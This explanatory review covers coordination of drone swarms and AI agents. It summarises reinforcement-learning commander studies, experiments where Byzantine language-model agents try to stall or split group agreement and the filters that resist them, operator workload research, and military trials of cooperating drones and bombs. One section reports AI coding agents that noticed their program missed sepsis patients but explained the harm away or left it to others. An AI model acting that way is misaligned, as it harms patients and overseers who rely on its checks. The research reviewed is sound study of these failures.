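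Researchers have tested layered command mainly with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a rule for choosing actions, called its *policy*, by trial and error from rewards. Layers can speed up this learning. The Robot Report's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning helping Army advance drone swarms* (2020), a republished US Army article, describes a method that trains small groups in parallel and then combines their controllers. The Army reported that the method cut learning time by 80% compared with a centralised approach and reduced performance by at most 5%.

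*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) describes a three-level hierarchy. A commander uses a simplified picture of the whole battle to set a goal for each manager. The manager turns this into more specific goals for its operators, which are individual units on the board, not people, and are the only level that moves and fights.

In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Black (2024) tested the idea in a wargame played on a hexagonal grid. Each side had between nine and 27 units and scored points for destroying enemy units, keeping its own and holding cities. At every level, the program could choose among several scripted and learned behaviours by predicting which would give the best final score. Each arrangement played 10,000 games against the same scripted opponent.

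| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Scripted units with no levels above them | 94.5 |
| Simple city-seeking rules at all three levels | −8.8 |
| The same scripted units under a scripted commander and managers | −151.7 |
| Full system, choosing among behaviours at every level | −948.6 |

Adding two levels of command to the scripted units made them perform worse. Black suggested that decisions at different levels may have conflicted, and noted that the parts had been tuned separately but never together. The score predictions were also less accurate for commanders, whose choices affected more units, than for the units below them.

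A simpler two-level version did much better. A learned manager chose an area of 19 hexagons for its three units, and scripted rules moved them there and controlled the fighting. This version averaged 490 points, compared with −0.9 for scripted units alone and −603 for units that each used a learned policy. The manager chose a new area only after all its surviving units had reached the previous one, so one slow unit could delay the next order.

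But this test was easier, because each side had six or nine units and each manager trained and played on the same ten starting positions. Black couldn't get the method to work when every game started from a new random position. The result shows that a learned manager can help in familiar situations, but combat rarely repeats a starting position.

### Commanders in simulated air combat

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) describes a commander policy trained to direct simulated fighter aircraft at a constant altitude. Separate policies had already learned to fight and to escape. For each aircraft, the commander chose between escaping and attacking one of the three nearest opponents. It chose again after a set number of steps or after an important event, such as the loss of an aircraft.

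The commander improved results for small teams. As teams grew, more fights ended in draws and wins became about as common as losses, a result the researchers would have expected without a commander. They suggested that seeing only three opponents was too little in a large battle, and that opponents suddenly switching from fighting to escaping may have disrupted the commander's coordination.

A newer version also did well with larger teams. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a realistic three-dimensional flight model with F-16 and A-4 aircraft. Each type of aircraft had its own commander policy, which chose between attacking, getting into position behind an opponent, and keeping away. In 1,000 simulated fights at each team size, the teams with commanders won 90% with three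 aircraft a side, 87% with five and 83% with ten.

The researchers compared this with a single policy that controlled each aircraft directly. The single policy never won, and it lost at least 94% of fights at every team size. But it had to learn against strong opponents from the start, while the other aircraft received staged training against gradually harder opponents. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the commander from that of the staged training.

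Comparison with the opponents gives better evidence that the commander helps. The opponents used the same trained manoeuvres but chose among them at random, attacking 70% of the time. In fights with three aircraft a side, the commander chose to attack only slightly more often, 76% of the time. Its advantage therefore probably came from matching the manoeuvre to the situation. An opponent with its own commander would be a harder test.

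The newer commander saw only two opponents at a time, one fewer than in 2023, and still won with ten aircraft a side, so a narrow view may not have been the main problem in the 2023 study. The 2025 tests ran ten times longer than the training fights, because large battles otherwise mostly ended in draws. Time limits may explain some of the draws in 2023, though the aircraft, weapons and training also differed between the two studies.

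Rewards also shape what a commander learns. The 2025 version gained points for destroying opponents, lost them when its own aircraft were destroyed or crashed, and otherwise had to find its own tactics. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for picking an opponent that the aircraft is well placed to attack, which builds some of the designers' tactics into the policy.

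Unlike drone 3, these commanders were not separate machines in the battle. In the 2025 study, the commander policy chose a manoeuvre for each aircraft from what that aircraft could observe, so no lead aircraft had to collect reports and radio orders to the rest. In Black's wargame, the commander and managers had no pieces on the board, so the enemy couldn't destroy them. The simulations therefore tested whether splitting decisions into levels helps, but not whether a team can keep fighting after losing its leader or its radio link to the leader.

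## Experiments with language-model agents that must agree

The commanders in those air-combat simulations picked from a short list of manoeuvres, but a human operator gives orders in sentences. Turning "keep an eye on both crossings and stay north of the river" into tasks requires either a prepared playbook or a program that can interpret free text, such as a large language model. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), a user describes a civilian job, such as covering an area or irrigating a field, and a language model directs the drones from take-off to completion by calling ready-made functions.

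Each drone could also carry its own *language-model agent*, a program in which a large language model reads messages, decides and acts. In *RALLY* (2025), the model on each drone outputs an intention in words. It then selects a target after an exchange with its neighbours, and ordinary software converts the target into coordinates. The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) describes drones whose models summarise nearby events and write negotiation messages, but pass only verified high-level commands to conventional planning software.

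Experiments have tested whether language-model agents can agree while playing number games, answering exam questions or writing software, but not in combat. Most of the experiments used networks that lost no messages.

### No fixed update rule

The proofs about averaging and auctions assume that every unit applies a known rule to the messages it receives. A language model has no such rule. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured what eight small open models did instead. Each model gave the probability that some claim was true, read a message with another agent's probability, and gave a revised figure. The weight it placed on the message is

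$$\lambda = \frac{x_i' - x_i}{x_j - x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's first figure, $x_j$ is the other agent's, and $x_i'$ is the revised one. If an agent at 40% reads a message that gives 60% and moves to 50%, $\lambda$ is 0.5. Averaging requires $\lambda$ to stay between 0 and 1, so the revised figure can't leave the range from 40% to 60%.

In 73,080 exchanges, the models often broke this condition. Some revised figures fell outside the range, and some moved away from the other agent's figure, which makes $\lambda$ negative. The weight also changed with the wording of the message. Dhayalkar then fitted a rule to each model's behaviour and used it to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the groups came to agree confidently on false claims, no matter how the network was connected. The largest model had only nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers, a rough measure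 of a model's size), and the simulations didn't run the models themselves. Still, a designer can't assume that the convergence proofs cover a group of language-model agents just because its network is well connected.

### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked groups of agents to agree on one whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent starts with a random number. In every round, it sends all the others a proposed number with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is valid if all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No agent benefits more from one number than from another.

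When all the agents are honest, a few lines of ordinary code solve this game in one round by having every agent take the lowest number on the list. The language models had no such rule in their instructions, and in 600 runs without a Byzantine agent they reached valid agreement less than half the time.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Smaller model (Qwen3, 8 billion parameters) | 15.8% |
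| Larger model (Qwen3, 14 billion parameters) | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Larger model, instructions mention possible traitors | 59.1% |
| Larger model, instructions don't mention traitors | 75.4% |

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones, all running the larger model. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. These attackers were weaker than the ones in the Byzantine generals problem, because they had to send everyone the same message and couldn't block or forge messages. They rarely got the group to accept a bad number, and most failed runs reached the time limit instead.

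The stopping rule makes it easy to stall the game. With eight honest agents and four Byzantine ones, two thirds of the group is eight, so one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going. The instructions may also have contributed, because when they warned of traitors, one line required all agents to propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the honest ones. An honest agent that followed the first line would keep waiting for a traitor to agree.

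A stalled vote is safer than agreement on a false target, but drones that decide by vote would still need a default action for when they can't agree, such as drone 1's return at 14:20.

### What agents are told about each other

The warning about traitors lowered agreement even when there were no traitors. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in a game that resembles the two generals problem. Four agents each broadcast one word, then choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Choosing the stag earns an agent 10 points if all four choose it and nothing otherwise, while choosing the hare always earns 3.

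In some runs, each agent could read messages from only two of the other three. When the instructions explained this restriction, all four agents chose the stag in 5% of rounds. When the instructions didn't mention it, all four chose the stag in every round. The restriction was the same in both cases, so it alone can't explain the difference. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the explanation led agents to reason about players whose intentions they couldn't read. But the second set of instructions also left out the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

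A designer who didn't tell drones about gaps in their network would be taking a risk in the valley, because drone 1 needs to take into account that it may have missed a recall. It would be safer to have ordinary software handle missing messages, using expiry times and sequence numbers, than to let a language model decide what the gaps mean.

The same study added an agent that always announced "stag" and hunted the hare, which made full cooperation impossible under the rules. The honest agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Agents running Mixtral or DeepSeek models usually switched to the hare for good, while those running Qwen or Llama mostly kept choosing the stag and earned almost nothing. A mixed group may therefore split after one betrayal, even though all its honest members have the same evidence.

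### Filtering messages before the model reads them

Anand and Pappas tested whether the trimmed list from classical theory, which drops the highest and lowest values, could help language models agree. Fifteen honest agents, all running a three-billion-parameter Llama model, had to reach the same whole number between 0 and 50 within a fixed number of rounds. The agents held no vote on stopping, and any common number counted as agreement. The Byzantine agents had instructions to split the group, some by proposing high numbers and others low ones.

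With 15 honest agents, the bound $N \geq 3B + 1$ allows up to seven Byzantine ones. The unfiltered groups often failed well below that limit. The table shows how often they agreed at three settings of the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its output is.

| Temperature | 2 Byzantine, no filter | 2 Byzantine, filter | 4 Byzantine, no filter | 4 Byzantine, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
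| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

This is consistent with the theorem, which states only that a suitable method exists and doesn't guarantee that any set of agents will find it. The filter is ordinary code that removes numbers before the model reads them, so the improvement doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. The filter also worked when Anand and Pappas set it to remove more values than necessary. Groups with no Byzantine agents agreed in 60% of runs without the filter and in all runs with it. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in getting the models to settle on one number, even without an attack.

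The evidence is thin, because each figure in the table comes from only ten runs of one small model. In another test with two Byzantine agents, the success rate without the filter rose from 40% to 70% and then fell to 20% as the number of rounds increased, for no clear reason. The filter also worked with more than seven Byzantine agents, but only because these attackers pushed towards the extremes. On a network where not every agent could reach every other, agents within the theoretical limit already did well without the filter, and adding it helped little.

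Written answers can't be trimmed by size, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a quality score instead. Each agent answers a question, then scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers between 0 and 1. It discards up to a set number $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. For example, if $F$ is 2 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, it discards the answers scored 0.4 and 0.2 and keeps the others.

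The receiver has to do the scoring, because an attacker can lie about its own confidence. An earlier method relied on each agent's stated confidence. Lee and colleagues compared it with receiver scoring in groups of seven: four strong models, two weaker ones and one attacker that claimed full confidence. On 100 mathematics problems, the majority of honest agents ended up with the right answer 38–49% of the time under the earlier method and 78–79% under receiver scoring.

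They also tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on math competition problems. Four agents using this model shared a network with three attackers. The four agents solved every problem before any discussion. After six rounds, their accuracy was 10% under the earlier method and 93% under the new one. The filter prevented most of the drop in accuracy, but the agents still did slightly better on their own.

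Three attackers out of seven is more than the classical bound allows. The method can still work because a capable model can check a mathematical answer itself, and because the attackers only repeated wrong answers from a weaker model. A drone can't check another drone's sighting of a truck behind a hill this way. It can only judge whether the report sounds plausible, and a skilled attacker would make false reports sound plausible. Scoring also takes many calls to a language model. For $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, the method needs $n(1 + 2T)$ calls, or 91 for seven agents and six rounds.

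A group could instead vote on one leader's answer at a time. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a Byzantine leader can then waste whole rounds, and that a majority may accept a mediocre answer because they have no better one to compare it with. The paper's design evaluates all the answers at once. Lee and colleagues object that this requires every evaluating agent to have a link to every answering agent, which a mesh radio network can't guarantee.

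### Stronger models on other tasks

The number games used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which were far behind the leading models of late 2026. No one appears to have published a repeat of either game with those leading models, but tests on other tasks give some idea of what would change.

Simple agreement was easy for the better models of 2025. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether groups of four to 16 agents could agree on either 0 or 1 by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed every time, and almost always elected a single leader. Problems closer to task allocation were harder. The best model succeeded in 75% of tests where agents had to form pairs, and in 62% of those where neighbours had to take different roles. In a separate test of scale, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, failed almost completely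 in groups of 100.

Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested six newer models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, all set to use little reasoning. Four agents had to estimate how many workers a business would need in each role the following week, and each agent held one fact that the others lacked. A run succeeded if, for every role, the middle estimate was within one worker of the right answer and the agents' estimates were within one worker of one another. When agents sent explanations with their numbers, 220 of 240 runs succeeded, compared with eight when they sent only numbers.

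Averaging fails on this kind of task, where each agent holds a different part of the facts. Suppose a site normally needs ten workers, and each of four agents knows of a different contract that needs two more. They all estimate 12, but the right answer is 18. A trimmed average, the filter that helped small models agree, would keep them at 12 because it can't leave the range of their starting values. Four drones that each count different vehicles in the same convoy would have the same problem if they averaged their counts.

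Gao's second task involved two problems that also arose in the valley. Six agents held facts that included two descriptions of the same contract in different units, and a new contract that had since been cancelled. The agents had to count the first contract once and ignore the second, much as drones must merge two reports of one truck and drop an order that the operator has withdrawn. With explanations, the middle estimate was right in 164 of 240 runs, but in only 92 of those did the agents also agree with one another. Claude Sonnet and Opus succeeded in 78 of their 80 runs, while the other four models succeeded in 14 of 160. Nobody had told the agents to agree, which may account for some of the remaining disagreement.

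Explanations also helped when a member left partway through. If the departing agent had explained its numbers, the group succeeded in 41 of 48 runs when the agent left without notice and in 32 when the others were told. If the agent had sent only numbers, the group succeeded in 20 and 14 runs respectively. When a drone states its evidence before it is lost, the group can still use that evidence, though the drone's messages take up more of the radio's capacity. Gao ran each of these settings only once per model and problem.

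Instructions to compromise make a large difference. In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026), five agents with conflicting priorities planned the software for a medical app. They ran on GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.8. In eight of nine runs, they came close to agreement within nine to 18 rounds, and the ninth run narrowly missed when it reached its text limit. But each agent had instructions to move towards the others in every round, and in tests without those instructions, disagreement often grew. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas measured only how close the agents came to one another, so a group could score well by compromising on a poor plan.

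Capable models can also block one another because they reason alike. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents competed for shared resources without communicating. When they acted one at a time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never deadlocked. When all five acted at once, the deadlock rate was 25% for GPT-5.2, 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. If every agent reaches for the same resource for the same good reason, none gets what it needs, a problem that an auction avoids by using a fixed rule to break ties.

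### When every agent leaves the check to another

A group can also agree on a plan, divide the work properly and still produce a bad result because no member checks the combined work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running the same Claude model. In each team, a manager divided a programming job among eight coders, who reported to the manager and had no direct contact with one another. Drone 3 directs its subordinates in the same way.

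One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Given the patients and prices in the task, catching 95% of cases cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to give up one goal. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five points or less for the two weakest.

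The pattern didn't hold on a second job, a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a test of one agent, or of a team on one task, doesn't predict how a team will behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which members leave a problem to someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, found that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some coders noticed the harm but explained it away or treated it as another agent's problem.

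The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught compared with an ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that gain the three recorded behaviours statistically account for.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught | Part explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
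| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document was a specification that the manager published before dividing the work. Combining the two was the most reliable approach on both programming jobs, although it closed only part of the gap for one model on the news recommender. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Group chat helped some of the stronger models on the sepsis job but was unreliable overall.

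The statistical explanation is weaker for the news recommender, where the recorded behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. The study also used only Claude models. A third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, gives some further support. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of delegation raised their score above the single agent's.

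In the valley, drone 5 relays radio traffic from the ridge and might have a clear view of the ford after drone 2 disappears. If its task covers only the relay, it may report nothing. Much like the safety document, a signed mandate on every drone would make each one more careful about its own orders, but it wouldn't give any of them the job of checking that both crossings are covered. One drone would need that job explicitly, with authority to alert the operator or reassign the others. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test what happens when a team loses its safety lead halfway through, as a drone group under fire might.

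## Experiments with people who supervise groups of machines

A drone assigned to check the others' work can alert the operator when a crossing goes unwatched, but the alert helps only if the operator has time to look into it. A 2009 review of people searching for targets with ground robots put the limit at four to nine or more robots per person, depending on how much the robots could do alone and how demanding the surroundings were. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010), in *RoboLeader*, cite that estimate as a reason to put a controller between the person and the robots.

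### An agent that plans the routes

RoboLeader, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, is a program that replans routes for a team of robots. Thirty people from the Orlando area each ran two simulated scouting missions, one with four robots and one with eight. They watched the robots' video and looked for ten armed insurgents and ten bombs. Six times per mission, a robot needed a new route because of an event such as a blocked road or a report of a hostile area. One group had to notice this and replan by hand, while the other received a new route from RoboLeader and could accept or change it.

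| Average result | 4 robots, by hand | 8 robots, by hand | 4 robots, RoboLeader | 8 robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Score on awareness questions | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Reported workload | 67 | 71 | 61 | 67 |

RoboLeader shortened the average mission from 23.8 minutes to 20.7, but it made no statistically significant difference to any of the measures in the table, probably because it planned routes but the person still had to watch all the video. People found fewer targets with eight robots than with four, knew less about what was going on and reported a higher workload.

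The RoboLeader group also enlarged the robots' video images less often. Chen and colleagues call this complacency, although people who enlarged fewer images didn't find significantly fewer targets.

RoboLeader helped more with a task that was mostly geometry. In a second *RoboLeader* report, Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011) had 28 people use four ground robots to trap a moving truck, whose position came from a drone. People working by hand trapped the truck 63% of the time. Those with RoboLeader's help trapped it 89% of the time and reported a lower workload. RoboLeader did better when fully automated than when it shared the work with a person. Unlike blocking a truck's exits, deciding whether to stop it may not have a clear right answer.

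### When the agent is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence against it. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, tested for it with a simulated convoy of three vehicles. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested six route changes per scenario. Four were right, and participants had to reject the other two. Some participants saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason, and some saw a more detailed reason.

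Participants who saw a reason made better decisions and showed less bias than those who saw none. When the reason was more detailed, performance fell and bias rose again. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) also tracked eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*. They concluded that people who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while those who saw the most detail were more likely overwhelmed.

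The effect also depends on what else the operator knows. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared people who had information only about the convoy's current route with people who also had information about the suggested alternative. In the better-informed group, seeing the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Extra detail that made the situation ambiguous was still associated with worse performance, but also with faster decisions. People struggling through too much information would probably have decided more slowly, so some may instead have stopped trying and accepted the suggestion.

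In the valley, the message "drone 4 is going to the ford because drone 2 missed three reports" gives the operator a reason to check. Adding every drone's signal strength and battery level might make the operator's decision worse.

A single accuracy figure for an agent doesn't predict how well a person will work with it, because the kind of error it makes also matters. In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) made RoboLeader's advice either 60% or 90% reliable and prone either to false alarms or to missed events. The type of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. Wright and colleagues list consistent reliability, along with inexperience and high workload, among the conditions that encourage people to trust a system too much.

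### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

In these experiments, RoboLeader usually waited for the person's approval. A widely used scale of automation, which Wright and colleagues summarise, has ten levels, from a system that offers no help to one that ignores the person. Systems in the middle of the scale act only if the person approves, and those at the next level give the person a set time to veto an action before it starts. Systems at higher levels act first and report afterwards. An operator can still control such a system through limits set in advance, such as those in a signed mandate.

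| Form of supervision | Operator's work during the mission | What happens if the operator doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Examine each request | The machine doesn't act |
| Veto | Find the bad requests before time runs out | The machine acts |
| Limits set in advance | Watch for situations the limits didn't foresee | The machine acts within the limits until they expire |

The last column also applies when an enemy jams the link to the operator. Under approval, the group can't take new actions, while under veto every action goes ahead without a human check. A designer could require proof that each request reached the operator's screen, but that wouldn't show that the operator had read it.

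### A time budget for judgement

Suppose drone 3 sends the operator eight requests a minute, and each needs twenty seconds of thought. That is 160 seconds of work for every 60 seconds available, so the operator can examine three. In general, if $r$ requests arrive per minute and each needs $s$ seconds, the share that one person can examine is at most

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{60}{r\,s}\right)$$

which here is 37.5%. It is lower if the operator also has to watch video or talk to colleagues.

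If the other five requests wait, the queue grows by five a minute. After ten minutes it holds 50 requests, and the newest will wait almost 17 minutes, by which time the truck will have gone. The operator could instead answer all eight in 7.5 seconds each, or examine three and approve the other five unread. The log then records eight approvals a minute, as it would if the operator had considered every one. If one request in eight is wrong and the operator picks three at random to examine, the wrong one has a 62.5% chance of going unexamined. The machines still can't act without the operator's click, but for most requests the operator's judgement no longer affects what they do.

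Even if the supervisor can veto actions, five a minute go ahead unexamined when the time to veto them runs out. Having enough time doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Wright and colleagues' participants had only six suggestions to consider per scenario, and some still accepted wrong ones.

Grouping requests can give the operator enough time to judge them again. If six of the eight requests are to move drones to new observation points north of the river, the operator can review them as a single plan on one map. If that takes twenty seconds, there is just enough time to examine the other two. Grouping works only when the operator can decide all six requests by answering one question. Six requests to attack six vehicles need six separate examinations, and letting the operator approve them all with one button would only hide the lack of time to examine each one.

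Slowing the machines to three requests a minute also keeps the workload within what one operator can handle, but it uses more battery and may lose the target. Three operators could handle all eight requests if they don't have to spend much time coordinating. The operator could also set limits that cover routine moves, so that the drones ask only about exceptions. Those limits can't cover decisions that law or policy reserves for human judgement.

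### One commander and a hundred robots

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!", based on the final exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA programme on urban swarms, in November 2021. The same arithmetic seems to rule this out, since one person could manage only 30 robots if each needed twenty seconds of attention every ten minutes.

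The commander worked in a virtual-reality headset, out of sight of the robots, and rarely directed them individually. Most robots began with a plan prepared before the mission. The commander could then order a tactic, such as searching the outside of a building, and let software choose suitable robots nearby. Drones with low batteries could call for replacements themselves.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening load. The networks had been trained on an earlier laboratory task in which one person supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The headset had no eye tracker, so the team used an average from a model for visual load. The combined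 scale ran from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counted as overload.

Of 12,181 estimates over twelve shifts, 377 were in the overload range, or 3.1%. Eight of the twelve shifts had at least one. More than half came from two shifts with the same commander:

- On 16 November, the team launched as many vehicles as possible for visiting officials. Vehicles blocked one another near the launch area, and the commander stepped in sooner than usual to get them moving. Over the first 35 minutes, 16% of estimates showed overload, compared with under 5% after the visitors left.
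- On 17 November, the radio network kept failing in strong winds. The longest overload of the exercise, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came as the team gave up on the real vehicles for a time and restarted with 30 simulated ones. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks, and the estimates stayed mostly normal.

The number of machines therefore seems to matter less than how often they need individual help. In interviews afterwards, one commander described feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles. It mixed real drones with simulated ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander also said "We were flying blind" about a time when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old.

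In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams explained that launching a prepared plan did not change the commander's workload, because it only took the press of a button. But one of the commanders pointed out that there was no real way to amend a plan during the mission. To respond to new information, commanders had to issue tactics by hand, and their workload tended to rise when they did.

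The 3.1% figure could be too high or too low. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which inflated the estimates of physical load. A constant value for visual load would hide any visual overload. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had years of practice, so the result may not hold for a newly trained soldier.

A bigger limitation is that the study measured workload but not judgement, so it didn't test how many wrong machine decisions a commander would catch. Printed tags represented enemies, civilians and bombs, and software looked up what each tag meant, so the commander never had to decide from an image whether a person was hostile. Adams and colleagues expect less reliable recognition could increase the workload.

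"A single human" also refers only to the person who gave the robots their tasks. Other people watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles. That team's swarm commander planned the mission but left direct control to a separate swarm operator.

### Changing group sizes and spoken orders

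Groups in combat lose members and receive replacements, so the operator's workload changes during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload.

When a clip had slightly fewer drones than the one before, people tended to rate it as demanding as when the number hadn't changed, or more so. After a small increase, they tended to rate it as equally or less demanding. When the number changed by eight or more, these differences disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. An operator who loses two drones out of twenty may therefore feel no immediate relief, and one who suddenly receives eight more may miss things. The effects of small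 changes were modest, and the viewers only watched the drones and did not direct them.

Language interfaces could reduce the work of giving orders. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), one instruction starts a mission for up to five drones. Its developers ran 255 simulated missions, none with a human operator, and describe its benefits for operators as hypotheses. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) notes that an earlier system for talking to a drone team hadn't been tested with people either.

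In *Chat with UAV* (2025), sixty participants with experience of drones or robots watched recordings of tasks and generally preferred the new language interface to the alternatives, though its delays on long, complex tasks weakened that preference. Watching a recording is very different from supervising a live mission, where the operator has to notice that the system has matched "the ford" to the wrong crossing while other requests keep arriving. Speaking an order may take five seconds instead of the minute needed to place waypoints, but the operator still needs time to check the resulting plan.

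## Military field trials

Field trials test the radios, software and operator together outdoors. Armies have run them with groups of drones since the mid-2010s, but most of the public record consists of press releases and short videos. These usually give how many machines flew and how many targets they hit. It is harder to learn who chose the targets, what data passed between the machines, or how many attempts failed.

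### From fifty aircraft to a cut link

The first trials mainly tested how many aircraft could fly at once. In August 2015, the US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 small fixed-wing aircraft together over Camp Roberts, California, in two groups of 25. The aircraft exchanged data by radio, each group followed a leader, and one operator gave orders to a whole group at a time. The flight showed that a team could launch that many aircraft and keep them apart, but it involved no targets or opponent.

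In October 2016, three Navy fighter jets released 103 hand-sized Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Pentagon reported that the drones made decisions collectively, without a leader, and adjusted when drones joined or dropped out of the group. Its video shows the drones' tracks gathering and circling, which is poor evidence of how they coordinated. Two other Navy efforts, SWARM and LOCUST, were more modest. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, SWARM put about a dozen autonomous boats through very simple manoeuvres, and LOCUST relied on choreographed manoeuvres.

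DARPA's CODE programme tested whether drones could cooperate with little communication. In tests in the Arizona desert in 2018 and 2019, a few real drones flew with a larger number of simulated ones. A mission commander supervised them at first. When communications failed or the testers blocked them, the aircraft kept working towards their existing goals and divided tasks among themselves using few messages.

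DARPA's 2021 OFFSET exercise, in which Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload, combined real and simulated vehicles. Simulated vehicles make a large group affordable, but they don't have flat batteries or bad antennas unless someone programs those faults.

### Bombs that agreed on their targets and missed them

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme applied the idea to weapons. Its engineers added a radio, a seeker that detects GPS jammers, and a processor for coordination to the Small Diameter Bomb, which normally glides to coordinates loaded before release. The bombs could act together only through *plays*, a term from American football. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* defines a play as an established behaviour that a group can switch on or off when the group meets conditions set in advance. One play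 might have two bombs strike at the same moment. The bombs could work out when to use a play and which target each would take, but they couldn't invent new plays. A mission planner also loaded rules of engagement, which the bombs used to rank the targets they found.

In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of these bombs. They made radio contact with each other, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. The jammer wasn't a top-priority target under the preloaded rules, so the bombs went on to identify the two targets that were.

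Up to that point the coordination had worked. The processor that handles coordination has to send the chosen coordinates to a separate navigation system, which steers the bomb. Because of what the laboratory called an improper software load, the processors never sent those commands. Each navigation system still held its original instructions, and both bombs hit a fail-safe location that planners had chosen in advance.

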